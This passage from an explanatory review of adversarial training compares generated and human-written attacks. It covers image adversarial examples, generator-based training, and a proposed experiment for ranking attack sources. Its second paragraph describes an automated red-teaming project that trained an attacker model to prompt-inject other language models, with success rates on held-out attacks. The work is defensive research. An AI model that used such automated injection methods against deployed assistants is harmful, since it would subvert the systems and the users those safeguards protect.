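Generated examples can be useful even if they are no better than human-written ones. *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) reports that questions generated to target a model's weaknesses substantially improved the reasoning of smaller language models in specialised fields.

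In the largest recent project, *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a model to attack other models while those models learned to resist it. They then used its attacks in training GPT-5.6, which resisted every prompt injection in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition. That set may have been too easy, because it was written against earlier models. On harder attacks and scenarios held out from training, GPT-5.6's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The result shows that training on generated attacks can protect against human ones, but ranking the two sources would require a matching model trained on human attacks.

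### Images that stay within the natural distribution

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, so natural images make up a tiny part of all possible images. Stutz and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples stay within that part. They made a dataset by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts. Because they knew exactly how the letters were made, they could search for the valid letter closest to any attacked image. The closest one was almost always the original letter, which means the perturbation had moved the image away from the valid ones.

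To make adversarial examples that stay among the valid images, they used a network that turns a picture into a short list of numbers $z$ and a decoder that turns such a list back into a picture. The attacker changes the numbers instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\left(f(\text{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\right)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the change and $\eta$ is its limit. With handwritten characters, the attack might remove the tail of an 8. The result looks like something a person could have written, whereas an ordinary perturbation looks like noise.

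A classifier that fails on such an image makes the same kind of mistake it makes on ordinary test images. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. With more pictures, the classifiers made fewer errors on clean test images and attacks that stayed within the distribution succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed.

Training on adversarial examples within the distribution made classifiers more accurate on clean images, especially when there were few training images. The benefit depended on the decoder. It was large for the letters, smaller for handwritten characters, and almost absent for clothing, which the decoder reproduced less well. For clothing, training on the worst-case rotations, shifts and similar changes restored the benefit without a decoder.

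Better accuracy on clean images did not make the classifier resistant to ordinary attacks. Resistance required ordinary adversarial training, which needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the same clean accuracy. The better choice of training examples therefore depends on whether the new inputs are natural variations or pixel perturbations.

### A generator that can't specialise in one classifier

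A generator trained against a single classifier can overfit to it, and other models may then learn little from the generator's perturbations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, tried to prevent this by giving the classifier new random parameters at the start of each pass through the training pictures. The parameters then stay fixed while the generator learns to raise the classifier's loss.

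These classifiers are untrained, so they contain no information about photographs. In a data-free attack, the source model's parameters supply that information, but here the generator can get it only from the pictures and labels. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that the generator must therefore learn patterns that belong to the data. Training a second generator against one fixed, fully trained classifier would test that explanation.

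The developer then freezes the generator and uses it to perturb pictures while training the final classifier. This is faster than ordinary adversarial training because the developer doesn't have to compute a new attack at every step.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The generator's budget was about 8 out of 255.

| Training | Clean pictures | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
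| Ordinary | 91.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Generator alone | 89.4% | 39.9% | 25.1% |
| Random erasing and AugMix, no generator | 92.6% | 46.9% | 33.6% |
| Generator, random erasing and AugMix | 92.3% | 54.6% | 48.8% |
| Adversarial training with projected gradient descent | 78.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

Random erasing covers part of a picture, and AugMix blends several altered copies of it. Together they helped more than the generator alone, so the 48.8% is not due only to the generator. Softened labels, which spread a little probability over the wrong categories, on their own raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 4.6% to 16.7%.

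Adversarial training was 19 points ahead under projected gradient descent but 6 points behind under the one-step attack. Wang, Li and colleagues note that the first result is expected, because this classifier had trained on the same ten-step attack used to test it. However, the classifier was also more accurate under projected gradient descent than under the one-step attack. This is odd because projected gradient descent is normally the stronger attack and, with the same budget, should reduce accuracy more. The result suggests that the two tests used different settings or that one of the attacks worked poorly.

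### How to test the training claim

The best model for such a test is an experiment with human writers. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned people to write questions that would fool a model or to write ordinary questions without one. They matched the number of questions for each passage and trained every model ten times. To compare human and generated attacks, an experimenter could start from one trained model and give separate copies 10,000 extra examples from one of four sources:

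- ordinary examples
- attacks that people wrote
- attacks from a generator fitted to human attacks
- attacks from a generator that has seen no human attacks

The ordinary examples show how much of any gain comes from more training alone. People should check the labels before the experimenter equalises the number of examples from each source. Otherwise, a source with many wrong labels would supply fewer usable examples. All copies should get the same number of training steps. Each should be trained at least five times, with newly drawn examples each time and, where relevant, a newly trained generator.

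Comparing equal numbers of examples shows which kind is more useful, but a developer with a fixed budget might be able to buy far more generated examples than human ones. A separate comparison at equal cost would show which kind is more useful for the money.

The amount of data can also change the ranking. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected examples over 20 rounds for the same kind of task as Sinha and colleagues. After four rounds, models trained on ordinary examples were the most accurate on a test set written by experts. After 20, models trained on attacks against a continually updated model made 26% fewer errors than those trained on ordinary examples. The experiment used only ten passages, so the ranking might change much later in a broader task. Comparing the sources at 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 training examples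 would show whether the ranking is changing as data is added. With four sources and five runs at each size, this requires training 60 models.

Each model then needs several tests, using examples kept apart from training in the way described earlier.

| Test inputs | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| Clean inputs | Whether the extra training harms ordinary performance |
| New attacks from each training source | How well each model resists its own type and the others |
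| An attack type that no model trained on | Whether resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks |
| Attacks that people write later | Whether resistance lasts when attackers adapt |

Testing only on the attack type used in training favours that type because a model can learn patterns specific to it, such as phrases a generator often uses, without becoming harder to fool in other ways. Kaushik and colleagues' results for the language model RoBERTa show how much the choice of test can matter.

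| Training questions | F1 on new questions that fooled BERT | F1 on new ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 71.2 | 84.8 |
| Ordinary questions | 65.3 | 88.9 |

Compared with models trained on ordinary questions, models trained on adversarial ones scored 6 points higher on one test and 4 points lower on the other. They usually did worse on 12 other question-answering datasets.

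Results from later attacks also need careful interpretation, because attackers keep the examples that fool the model they are attacking. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, people attacked a BERT model, and the researchers selected the questions that fooled it. BERT answered none of these questions exactly right, while RoBERTa, trained on the same original data, answered 7.3% exactly right. The difference is weak evidence about which model is more robust because of how the questions were selected.

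The experimenter should therefore have people attack every finished model, randomly assigning attackers to the models without telling them how each was trained. The main score is how often the attackers succeed, counting only attacks where other people confirm that the model's answer is wrong. Testing every model on the pooled attacks would also show whether an attack written against one model works on the others.

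For images, the same design could compare classifiers trained on universal patterns made with real pictures to classifiers trained on patterns made with noise. The experimenter would have to use both methods to make new patterns against each trained classifier. Old patterns might fail only because training had changed the parameters, even if new ones would work as well as before.
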